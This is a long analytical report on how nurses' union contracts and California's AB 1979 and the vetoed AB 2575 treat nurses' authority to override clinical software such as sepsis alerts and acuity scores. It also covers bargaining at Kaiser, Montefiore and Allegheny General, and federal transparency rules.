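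Massachusetts nurses rallied outside an AI forum and urged their hospital system to invest in staff, days before a strike authorization vote on September 24 (Kuchno, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*, 2026). Rallying there seems to have given them an audience and a way to contrast spending on software with spending on nurses. In November, more than 4,000 nurses at Brigham and Women's, one of the system's hospitals, ratified a new contract (Massachusetts Nurses Association, *Brigham Nurses Ratify New MNA Contract Providing Key Improvements that Benefit Patients*, 2026).

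### Kaiser's negotiations with the California Nurses Association

The association began negotiating a new Kaiser contract in July 2026. That month, The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) described a dispute about the roughly 1,000 nurses who answer advice calls. Seven current and former nurses said anyone who regularly spends more than 15 minutes on a call can expect criticism or a performance meeting. They said software also predicts each day whether they are unproductive, and that AI systems have rated their empathy and tone of voice.

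Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. She knew the call would distort her average call time for weeks. She has gone with colleagues to meetings where, she said, managers found that the nurse had done everything right except keep the call short. She hasn't seen anyone fired for long calls. Another nurse said she held back from comforting a woman newly diagnosed with terminal cancer because she feared a reprimand.

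Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance, and that its tools have human review. This conflicts directly with the nurses' account, and a copy of a monthly performance score would help settle the dispute. No software directed these nurses' treatment of patients, but if their account is right, measuring their speed affected the care they gave much as a protocol would.

On September 1, nurses picketed 22 Kaiser sites without stopping work. KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) quotes Cathy Kennedy, a union president, as saying that "patients are a lot sicker now" and that outcomes are better when nurses have fewer patients. Kaiser responded the same day in *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026), saying that its technology does not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment or replace them in patient care. It said these principles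 were "already written into our contract with CNA" and offered to share the contract.

If so, the nurses already have a promise that many unions are still seeking, and they are picketing anyway. One reason may be that the promise doesn't settle who decides when a tool has interfered with a nurse's judgment. A manager can say that a nurse is still free to use her judgment after she answers an alert, while the nurse can say that answering it already interfered with her judgment.

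Kaiser also said that it developed its patient classification system, the source of the acuity scores, "collaboratively" with the association's nurses. But in an earlier document, *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, apparently from 2017, Kaiser said it had told the union in June that it would replace GRASP, a system from the 1980s, with Epic Acuity. It said the contract allowed it to introduce technology that improved the quality and efficiency of care. It then offered nurse representatives paid time to discuss the system's features, rollout, training and process for raising concerns, and to consider whether an oversight committee was needed.

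Kaiser therefore seems to have chosen the product first and brought nurses in afterwards, though they may well have shaped it since. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update, Sept. 6 and 8, 2022* (2022) reports that the two sides tentatively agreed to expand training on the system for new nurses and for the registered nurses who act as its liaisons, but training nurses to use a score does not give them the power to change it.

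### How a contract can shift authority

Federal labor law requires a unionized private employer to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. It generally leaves the choice of products to management, although the union can ask to bargain over the effects on its members. A contract can go further in several ways, with different consequences for a nurse faced with a bad acuity score.

When a hospital has a duty to give notice, the union learns about a tool before it arrives. If the hospital must announce a new sepsis model 60 days ahead, nurses have time to ask what its positive predictive value was at similar hospitals and who will answer its alerts, though notice alone doesn't oblige the hospital to wait for good answers.

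A right to meet lets nurses put those questions to someone in charge. Melissa Beebe used this right at UC Davis before the BioButton arrived, and the hospital went ahead anyway. The right is much more useful if the hospital can't switch the tool on until it has replied in writing.

Joint committees can work on several tools over time, which suits software that a hospital keeps updating. Their power depends on the voting rules. On a committee with five members from each side, the nurses' side can block a tool if the hospital needs a majority to proceed. If the committee only makes recommendations, the hospital can ignore them.

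A ban on replacing nurses protects jobs, but a hospital could keep every nurse and still forbid them all to change an acuity score. A right to override the score would prevent that. The closest example is the memo on nursing hours that nurses won at Keck Medicine of USC, though a memo can be easier for management to withdraw than a contract.

Contract protections depend on enforcement. A union that thinks an employer has broken the contract files a formal complaint, called a grievance. If the two sides can't settle it, most contracts send it to a neutral arbitrator, whose decision binds both. This takes weeks at best and often months, so it can't correct staffing on the current shift. But the arbitrator can order a hospital to change a rule or to withdraw discipline from a nurse who overrode an alert, and managers who expect to lose may decide not to impose discipline.

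Arbitrators can enforce numerical requirements more easily than principles. If a contract requires one nurse for every four patients, an arbitrator needs only the roster to see that a unit with 24 patients and five nurses was one nurse short. If the contract instead requires that software "respect clinical judgment", the arbitrator has to decide whether a nurse who drew blood after an alert did so because she agreed with it, felt she had no choice, or found it quicker than arguing.

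### What the contracts provide

The fullest text is Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), settled on August 22, 2025. The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff, and bargains separately from the California Nurses Association. The other terms in the table come from descriptions by the parties or the press, including Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) and the California Nurses Association's *Tentative Agreement Reached*, on its contract with the University of California.

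| Contract | Wording or reported term | Use to a nurse who disagrees with software |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and the Alliance | Technology shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" | A principle to cite, but the text does not name who may intervene |
| Kaiser and the California Nurses Association, as Kaiser describes it | Technology does not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment or replace them in care | Grounds to object, if she can show interference |
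| Allegheny General, Pittsburgh | "First-ever agreement on artificial intelligence to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment" | Strongest on ratios, which anyone can count |
| Montefiore, New York, as the union describes it | "Safeguards against artificial intelligence for the first time" | Depends on what the safeguards forbid |
| University of California and the California Nurses Association, as the union describes it | "Nurses' professional judgment" guides "all floating decisions" | Grounds to contest a move to another unit, even if software proposed it |

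The University of California term is the most interesting of these because the union's summary doesn't tie it to AI. Floating means sending a nurse to work on a unit other than her own, and acuity software can lead to it by making a unit look overstaffed. A rule about the decision to float a nurse applies whether the suggestion came from a manager, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model, so it avoids arguments over whether a product counts as AI.

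The phrase "as appropriate" in the Alliance text does not specify when a human may step in, and the human could be a physician or a manager. The promise to inform the union covers only new AI that monitors workers' productivity or performance. It would apply to software like the tools the call-center nurses described, if their union were party to the agreement. It would not by itself require Kaiser to tell the Alliance about a new sepsis model. Disputes about the notice must go through the local contract rather than the national one, so enforcement depends on the terms of each local contract.

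That may matter less than it seems, because Kaiser and the Alliance unions moved many terms into local contracts during the 2026 settlement. Kaiser Permanente (2026) says it shifted the remaining topics to local bargaining tables in January to break a deadlock. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told members that terms on pay, benefits and working conditions would now be in their local agreement and that the union could file grievances over violations. *We Have Ratified Our Kaiser Contracts* (2026), from UNAC/UHCP, the union of nurses that had struck in January, lists September 30, 2029, as the new contracts' end date.

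The Alliance agreement also sets up a taskforce of five labor and five management members. It covers technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, so a single hospital's change to a protocol would normally fall outside it. The taskforce can discuss rollouts, identify training needs and make recommendations, but it cannot stop a rollout. It may also take up the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Its expected results include "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation" of AI, but not the withdrawal of a tool that doesn't work.

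Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, think more highly of the agreement. They call it the first comprehensive effort by a major health care employer and its unions to include workers in every phase of decisions about AI. A subgroup from both sides worked on it for more than 150 hours, using a method in which each party explains its interests before anyone defends a position. The biggest disagreement was over what "early involvement" meant. Labor wanted to take part from the moment Kaiser defined a problem and compared possible solutions. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some of the information is confidential and many parts of Kaiser make technology decisions.

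A company can't easily show a vendor's confidential bid to union representatives, although the representatives could sign the same confidentiality agreements as everyone else who sees it. But if nurses join the process only after the purchase, the remaining questions are mostly about training and rollout, as they were when Kaiser replaced GRASP. Under the compromise, the taskforce would work out how to involve workers early. The compromise also relied on Kaiser's existing unit-based teams, more than 3,500 groups of frontline staff and managers who work on local problems.

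The teams may matter more to bedside nurses than the taskforce, since a team on one ward can see that an alert fires at shift change and ask someone to retime it. The alert redesign at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta was roughly this kind of work. Kochan and colleagues warn that Kaiser still has to train the teams, get their ideas to people who can act on them, and make sure the taskforce's management members include executives who decide what to buy.

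Their praise calls for some caution. Kochan has studied the Kaiser partnership since it began in 1997, and before the talks he presented the parties with a framework for involving workers in AI. The case study explains well how the parties reached the agreement, but it came out in July 2026, too early to show whether any nurse had used the agreement to change a tool.

### Pittsburgh and the value of a staffing number

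Allegheny General's nurses took a more traditional approach. About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there belong to SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania. On October 15, 2026, 99 percent of those voting authorized a strike, and on October 26 they ratified a three-year contract that raises staffing levels across units and puts $35 million into wages. The union said the hospital had more patients each year and that those patients were older and sicker.

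The AI agreement was a small item on a list that also included pensions, health benefits and an end to forced switches between day and night shifts in the same week. The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, said it was "extremely pleased" with the contract and mentioned wages and benefits but not AI. This suggests that the dispute was mainly about wages and benefits.

Even so, combining staffing minimums with an AI clause could be effective. If the contract sets a minimum number of nurses for a unit, an acuity score can add a nurse but can't take one away, much as under California's ratios. An AI clause that protects the minimum would keep management from getting around it by arguing that software has reduced the need for nurses. The provision on clinical judgment is harder to assess. It would help nurses much more if it let them skip a protocol step after documenting their reasons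 than if it only repeated the principle that technology supports nurses.

### The Montefiore cuts

The New York State Nurses Association ended its strike at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx in February 2026 with a settlement whose AI safeguards it advertised as a first. An early test of the settlement came when Montefiore told 12 nurses, in letters dated May 28, that it would eliminate their positions on July 12. The fullest account is *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site. The outlet is partisan and accuses the union of selling out its members, so the article's conclusions warrant more caution than its dates.

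The 12 were utilization review nurses, who read patients' records, make the clinical case for a treatment or a longer stay, and argue with insurers that refuse to pay. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. The union said the hospital had begun automating the work earlier in the year with software from Datavant, a health data company. Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", but it would not explain the reorganization or who would do the work. The letters said management would look for suitable alternative jobs but did not guarantee any.

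The World Socialist Web Site concludes that the contract contains no meaningful protection, but the letters alone don't prove that. A clause could protect bedside care but not office-based reviewers, or it could give the union a grievance that takes longer than 45 days to resolve. Still, a clause meant to prevent AI from replacing nurses did not stop the hospital from sending the letters within four months. Unions negotiating elsewhere might reasonably ask employers to delay cuts until an arbitrator has ruled.

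These nurses don't answer sepsis alerts, so their case is only indirectly about authority at the bedside. It does involve judgment, because somebody has to notice when a denied patient is unusual and worth an appeal. If software assembles most cases and fewer nurses review them, the remaining reviewers, like nurses responding to alerts, could have the right to disagree but little time to do it.

### Jobs, leverage and judgment

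Hospital managers might say that unions talk about clinical judgment because it sounds better than job security. Some evidence supports this. The 2025 pickets followed layoffs, and the Massachusetts nurses used an AI forum to ask for more staff. At the session where Kaiser offered nurses time to review Epic Acuity, the union proposed one more nurse without a patient assignment on every shift at every hospital. GovTech's *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care* (2026) lists surveillance, layoffs and patient safety together as concerns of Kaiser workers and state labor leaders. Unions are supposed to defend jobs, and a popular cause gives them leverage.

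Other evidence doesn't fit that explanation. The BioButton threatened nobody's job and, if anything, created work, but Beebe still objected to it. Advice nurses' complaints about pressure to end calls are about care as well as working conditions. The Alliance unions signed a document that aims for faster adoption of AI in return for a say in it, which they would be unlikely to do if their goal were to keep software out.

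With acuity scores, the two motives can't be separated, because the nurse's judgment is about how many nurses the hospital should pay for. Kaiser says a typical staff nurse in Northern California earns over $100 an hour. Staffing one extra position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so the tenth nurse in the step-down example would cost at least $876,000 a year in wages. That gives the union a reason to think the score is too low and Kaiser an equally good reason to think it is about right. This conflict of interest affects hospitals' validation exercises as much as union surveys, which is a reason to have a third party measure the hours of care.

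A union's motive also has no bearing on whether its complaint is correct. For example, nurses on a picket line are right to say that most of the alerts in Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model were false.

The Pittsburgh contract could help separate the motives. It settles staffing until October 2029, so nurses there have less reason to complain about software as a way to get more colleagues. If they keep filing grievances about alerts and protocols, that would be good evidence that judgment matters to them for its own sake.

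## Laws on overriding clinical software

A contract binds only the employer that signs it, and most American nurses have no union. In 2026 the California Nurses Association sought rules for every hospital in California by sponsoring two state bills on "clinical decision support systems", the legal term for software that gives clinicians assessments or recommendations about a patient. AB 1979 requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' professional judgment. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing workers merely for overriding the software or for following it. National Nurses United called the pair the nation's strongest protections against untested AI in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575.

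### How AB 1979 shrank

Mia Bonta, who chairs the California Assembly's health committee, wrote AB 1979. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarizes the March 19 version, which would have barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional. Responding to a sepsis alert takes professional judgment, so the ban might have outlawed most of the alerts nurses complain about, along with promising systems such as CONCERN. The California Hospital Association, writing for nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, asked legislators to remove the ban, and on this point it had the better argument.

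Legislators replaced the ban in April. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed instead that hospitals ensure nobody made a clinical decision based solely on software output. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April 23 version also required hospitals to ensure that a licensed professional used independent judgment when reviewing and approving software-based decisions. A protocol like the one Adam Hart faced in Nevada, which went straight from an alert to fluids, would probably not have met that standard.

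The official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the duty then weakened. The wording changed from a professional who "exercises" independent judgment to one who "retains the ability to exercise" it. By July 2, the bill no longer prohibited relying solely on software, and it required hospitals only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians kept that ability.

Under the April wording, a hospital would have broken the law if a nurse approved every alert without thinking, whereas the final wording requires only that the hospital do enough to leave nurses free to disagree. The change is partly defensible, because a hospital can't control whether a tired nurse thinks about each alert. But the rule against relying solely on software was the easiest part to check, since an inspector could read a protocol and see whether it required someone to examine the patient before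 treatment began.

The California Hospital Association ended up neutral on the bill, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). In August the Medical Board of California still listed Epic as opposed and Kaiser Permanente as opposed unless amended, though it warned that its list might be out of date.

### What AB 1979 requires

GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text of the law, which should take effect on January 1, 2027. Its main provision requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to ensure that, whenever software output informs a patient's care, a licensed provider can still exercise independent professional judgment within her scope of practice.

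The law also bars AI from independently performing any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person. California requires a registered nurse to assess each patient directly, so a hospital could not let software complete that assessment alone. A hospital may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work either, for example by having an app guide a nursing assistant through an assessment that only a nurse may do. These rules protect nurses from being replaced more clearly than they protect a nurse who disagrees with an alert.

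The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital might comply by having a written policy that nurses may decline to follow an alert, a place in the record for their reasons, and a physician available by phone. It might also argue that it only needs to state that its software "supports" clinicians. A court or regulator will have to decide, but the law provides few ways to bring the question before either. Physicians who violate the law answer to the state's medical boards. If a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the relevant board can seek an injunction. The law leaves regulators' existing powers unchanged, but it sets no fine for hospitals, gives nurses no way to complain and doesn't forbid retaliation. Earlier versions would have placed the duty in the state's health facility licensing law, where a violation is generally a crime.

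Bonta's own evidence raises doubts about how much the law can do. She cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients from chest images with 73 percent accuracy on their own, 76 to 78 percent with help from a well-designed model, and 62 percent with help from a systematically biased one. The clinicians were free to disagree with the biased model, but it still misled them. According to the Assembly health committee's analysis of AB 2575, explaining how the model had reached its answer did not solve the problem. A nurse's freedom to disagree therefore won't help much if the software is bad and she has no independent reason to doubt it.

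The law's definition of the software may also leave out fixed rules. It covers an "artificial intelligence system" whose output aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, and it defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. That should include a machine-learned sepsis model. It may not include a fixed rule such as qSOFA, the three-part check behind the alerts in the Saudi trial, even though a protocol can bind a nurse to such a rule as tightly as to a machine-learned score.

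It is less clear whether acuity scores are covered. A nurse could argue that a score that leaves her unit short-staffed affects the timing of care. The hospital could reply that staffing is a management decision, not a clinical one. Until it was amended on August 21, AB 2575 covered software used to inform decisions about the "provision, timing, or course of patient care", which fits acuity scores better. The amendment replaced that wording with the narrower definition now in AB 1979. The California Federation of Labor Unions, a co-sponsor of AB 2575, had named acuity scores and nurses' workloads among its reasons for the bill, but the final text mentions neither.

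### How AB 2575 changed

Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The legislative record published by CalMatters (2026) contains the later versions, and the table lists the main changes.

| Version | What workers would learn about the software | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Details of each tool at the time of use, including notice that a worker may override it | Covers overriding and following software; employers may not use technology to "replace or limit" judgment |
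| April 23 | Written notice, including the right to override when the standard of care or the law requires it | Applies only if the punishment is "based solely" on the override or reliance; the ban on replacing judgment goes |
| June 18 | A list of systems and a summary of each, on request; no override notice | Unchanged |
| August 13 | Still on request | Adds a list of duties that employers can still enforce, including their own policies |
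| August 20 | Hospitals may pass on the vendor's information, and the state will not check its accuracy | A policy that makes workers defer to software is not an enforceable duty |
| August 28 | Nothing | Unchanged |

Of the provisions in AB 2575, the override notice would have done the most to settle disputes like the one over Melissa Beebe's blood draw at UC Davis. The notice was still in the bill when it went to the full Assembly (California Assembly, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026), but Ortega replaced it with a right to ask for information in the June 18 amendments (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026).

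That was a large concession, because a nurse has to know that a tool exists and have time to ask about it. The same amendments dropped a duty to tell staff about a new system at least 90 days before its first use. They also dropped the list of a tool's inputs, the kind of information Beebe had used to challenge the BioButton's value for detecting strokes.

California's AB 2575 had no disclosure rules by the time it reached Governor Newsom. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) still mentions an override notice in its short summary, but the final text on the same page doesn't contain one.

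### Blamed for following, punished for overriding

Supporters argued that nurses may be blamed for harm if they follow a bad recommendation and disciplined if they reject it. Ortega said that employers press workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers face "professional and legal blame" when a recommendation fails. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, quotes her fact sheet as saying that employers are forcing health care workers to use AI tools. The California Nurses Association added that hospitals choose the technology, but clinicians often bear the consequences of its mistakes.

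The argument describes the risk well, but the record doesn't show how often either part of that risk occurs. The supporters' case in the Senate's final analysis names no nurse whom a hospital disciplined for an override. The same analysis cites a 2023 medical journal article reporting that no US court had yet considered liability for injuries caused by relying on AI-generated information. Beebe's blood draw is a better argument for the bill than any disciplinary case because she complied believing she might be punished.

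AB 2575 would have barred employers from disciplining a nurse solely for rejecting an alert or solely for acting on one. Protecting only overrides would have given nurses a reason to ignore alerts they were unsure about.

AB 2575 addressed the risk of legal blame by limiting what defendants could argue in court. Suppose a protocol tells a nurse to give two liters of fluid after an alert, she doesn't notice the patient's dialysis catheter, and the fluid injures him. If he sues the company that built the software, the company might argue that the nurse's failure to override the alert was a "superseding cause", a later event so important that it ends the company's responsibility. The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from making that argument.

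The company could still have argued that the nurse or the hospital shared the blame, that the software hadn't caused the injury, or that it had warned the hospital about the system's limits. The bill removed one complete defense and created no new grounds for a lawsuit. It exempted malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so a doctor sued over her own care could still have used that defense.

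California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto a developer can still try to put all the blame on the nurse. Hospitals probably had less to lose from the vetoed change. A hospital is usually responsible for the negligence of nurses it employs, so blaming the nurse wouldn't get it out of the case. The defense is more useful to a developer, or to a hospital when the person who failed to override the software was a physician it doesn't employ.

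### Whether the bill put workers beyond discipline

Hospitals, physicians' groups, insurers, technology companies and local chambers of commerce opposed AB 2575. Opponents included Kaiser Permanente, Stanford Health Care, Sutter Health and the University of California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, as an opponent, but the Osteopathic Medical Board of California, which regulates physicians, supported the bill.

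The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter to senators dated August 18, argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. It said a hospital could be liable for responding to a clinician's mistake with peer review, discipline or other remedies, and so would have no way to address the harm. Opponents also told the Senate that the bill would create a new protected class of workers who could make subjective decisions without accountability.

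Their worry has a basis, since the San Diego study found that nurses do dismiss correct alerts. If a nurse clears ten alerts in a row without looking at the patients, the hospital has to be able to stop her.

The letter's claim that hospitals would have "no ability" to respond to harm was wrong about the bill as it stood. From April onward, the bill banned only punishment based solely on the override or reliance. From August 13, five days before the letter, it also stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice, exercise independent judgment, follow the employer's policies, and obey the regulation that requires a registered nurse to assess each patient. An employer accused of retaliation could present evidence that it had acted because the worker failed in one of these duties.

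But the August 13 version favored hospitals too much. If workers had to follow every employer policy, a hospital could require nurses by policy to act on every alert, then discipline a nurse for breaking the policy instead of for overriding the software. The August 20 amendments closed that loophole by excluding from a worker's duties any policy, procedure or protocol that required her to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding the software.

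This was the strongest protection in the bill, and it would have caused arguments about which protocols require deference to software. A protocol that tells nurses to draw blood whenever the software flags a patient seems to require it, but one that tells them to draw blood from any patient with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure does not, because nurses find those signs themselves. Hospitals could have rewritten many protocols in the second form. That might have been a good result, since nurses would then examine patients before treating them, as California's nursing law describes.

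The word "solely" further limited the protection, because a manager who wants to discipline a nurse can often find a second reason, such as late charting. AB 2575 also lacked the 120-day presumption of retaliation in the existing law on complaints. A dishonest hospital could probably have worked around the bill.

Opponents also raised some stronger objections. They complained that the disclosure rules assumed every tool was a modern AI model, so hospitals with older software would have to fill in categories that made no sense for it. They also pointed out that compliance costs about the same for large and small hospitals, which would do the most harm to hospitals serving poor patients. Legislators addressed both complaints on August 28 by deleting the disclosure rules.

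Opponents also said that hospitals extensively review every tool, and that the workers who will use it take part. But in the California Attorney General's 2022 survey, many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they lacked insight into how vendors modeled the data. Nurses at those hospitals are unlikely to have that information either.

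After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still described the bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is true for a nurse who examined the patient, used reasonable judgment and turned out to be wrong, but the hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who was careless.

### The vote and the veto

On August 28, the bill got 18 votes in favor and 10 against in the Senate, three short of the 21 it needed. Senators agreed to reconsider it, the disclosure rules were removed, and it passed on August 31 with 21 votes. The Assembly approved the changes the same day by 51 to 16. The timing suggests that removing the disclosure rules won the last three votes, although the record doesn't give the senators' reasons.

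Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom objected in his veto message that the ban on retaliation would leave the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law, to decide questions about clinical standards that the office has no expertise in. According to Bihorac, the message did not discuss the provision on legal defenses.

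The final text was meant to prevent this problem. It did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a ruling on retaliation would not have settled a malpractice case or a licensing matter. Labor officials already decide why an employer punished a worker, even though they are not experts in the worker's job.

Newsom's objection still had some merit. If a hospital says it suspended a nurse for careless practice, and she says it was for overriding an alert, the commissioner has to decide which explanation is true. That is hard without some idea of what a careful nurse would have done. The commissioner could have taken expert evidence on that question, or the bill could have sent it to the nursing board, much as Texas leaves a similar judgment to a committee made up mostly of nurses. Either approach would have answered the objection without weakening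 the protection.

The objection doesn't apply to the provision on legal defenses, which judges and juries would have handled. If Bihorac's account is complete, nobody outside the governor's office knows whether Newsom would have signed a bill containing only that provision.

He had already vetoed a similar 2022 bill, AB 858, which would have let workers at general hospitals override health software and clinical guidelines in a patient's interest, but only with the approval of the patient's physician. It would also have barred retaliation against workers who asked to do so. AB 2575 did not require a physician's approval, and he vetoed it too.

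Newsom approved seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, including limits on using AI to fire people (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California". Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labor federation, said there was still work to do on AI in health care. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The last votes on the bill fell six short of that in the Senate and three short in the Assembly. Newsom has finished his last scheduled legislative session, so a new version would probably go to his successor.

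### A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert

Suppose that in 2027 a sepsis alert fires for a man recovering from surgery at a California hospital. His nurse examines him, finds that his pulse is fast because he is in pain, and treats the pain with medicine his physician has already ordered. She charts this and dismisses the alert. The hospital's protocol requires a blood draw for every flagged patient, and a week later the hospital suspends her for three days because she did not draw his blood.

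| Question | Under AB 1979 and existing law | If AB 2575 had also become law |
|---|---|---|
| What is her main argument? | The hospital didn't take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment | The hospital punished her solely for an override |
| Who hears it? | An arbitrator, if she has a union contract, or possibly a court | The Labor Commissioner as well |
| Does the protocol help the hospital? | Yes, unless she can show that it left no room for judgment | Probably not, since it made her defer to the software |
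| Can she get help while the case is pending? | AB 1979 provides none | The commissioner could order temporary relief |

Under the law as signed, the hospital would say that its policy supports clinical judgment and that she could have phoned a physician. That might well count as a reasonable step. AB 1979 still helps her, because an arbitrator could read it alongside the contract. It might also help her invoke the Labor Code's protection for workers who refuse to take part in breaking the law, if she can argue that a protocol with no room for judgment is illegal. No court has ruled on this, and a nurse with a three-day suspension may not want to pay to bring the first case.

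Under AB 2575, her complaint would have been much simpler, and she would probably have won. She had examined the patient and recorded her findings, so the hospital would have struggled to name a duty she had neglected, other than following the software.

The result would have been the opposite if she had cleared the alert from the nursing station without seeing the man. The hospital could then have suspended her under either version of the law, because she would have failed to use independent judgment and perhaps to assess him properly. AB 2575 protected nurses only when they had exercised judgment.

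The hardest case is one in which a nurse examines a patient carefully and overrides the software, but the patient turns out to have sepsis. The hospital would say that a competent nurse would have recognized it. The nurse would say that the signs were ambiguous and that the hospital was punishing her for disagreeing with the computer. This is the dispute Newsom didn't want the commissioner to handle, and it is probably the most likely to arise, because managers have little reason to investigate an override that did no harm.

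The bill would have given a nurse less protection against licensing discipline and malpractice suits. The nursing board could still have disciplined her for overriding an alert, and the patient could still have sued her. If she had followed the alert and the treatment had injured the patient, the hospital could not have punished her merely for relying on its software, and the developer could not have claimed that her failure to override the alert ended its own liability.

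### Rules in other states

Some other states have regulated insurers' use of AI in health care instead of hospitals'. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Washington's SB 5395 bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care during prior authorization. A licensed or qualified health professional must make the final decision to refuse care. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals who make such decisions to base them on their own medical judgment, not on an AI recommendation.

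California dropped a similar rule from AB 1979. Requiring a human decision may be easier at an insurance company, where each refusal is a separate document that somebody can sign. A nurse makes dozens of small decisions in a shift, many of which are never recorded. But starting treatment under a sepsis protocol is also a distinct event with a recorded time, so legislators could require a clinician to confirm it first.

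Oregon took a narrower approach in 2025, when it barred AI from using titles such as "registered nurse". California passed a comparable law the same year, AB 489, which holds AI companies to its ban on falsely implying a health care license. These laws protect patients from mistaking a chatbot for a nurse, but they don't affect what a nurse may do about an acuity score.

### Federal rules on explaining a score

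Federal law doesn't give nurses a right to override clinical software, but it affects how much they can learn about the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can avoid that regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

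This gives developers a reason to explain their software's output, but software that fails the test isn't illegal. It may have to meet the rules for devices, and a nurse could still receive a score without an explanation. The test also applies to the product rather than to conditions on the ward. A screen might list the five measurements that raised a patient's score, but that wouldn't help a nurse who had no time to open it. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and loosened its approach to some of this software, so the pressure on developers may weaken.

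The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies electronic record systems, adopted the more useful rule for nurses in January 2024. The rule covers predictive tools that certified developers supply with their software. Developers must provide information such as a tool's intended use, the uses they caution against, its output, and how they validated it and checked it for fairness. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified records to take part in some Medicare payment programs.

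The rule covers much of the software in hospitals. In a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79 percent of those, or about half of all hospitals, used models from the company that supplied their records software. The requirements don't apply to a model that a hospital builds itself, as Duke did, or buys from another company, unless a certified developer supplies it as part of its own product. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements for AI tools.

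Even at full strength, the federal rule requires developers to provide the information but gives a bedside nurse no right to get it from her employer. Until its last week in the legislature, AB 2575 would have required hospitals to give any nurse who asked a set of information, much of it drawn from the federal rule's list. SB 503, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1979, requires developers and hospitals to identify, document and reduce certain risks of bias. That may lead to better scores, but a nurse who wants to know why the software flagged her patient still depends on what her hospital will tell her or what her union contract requires.
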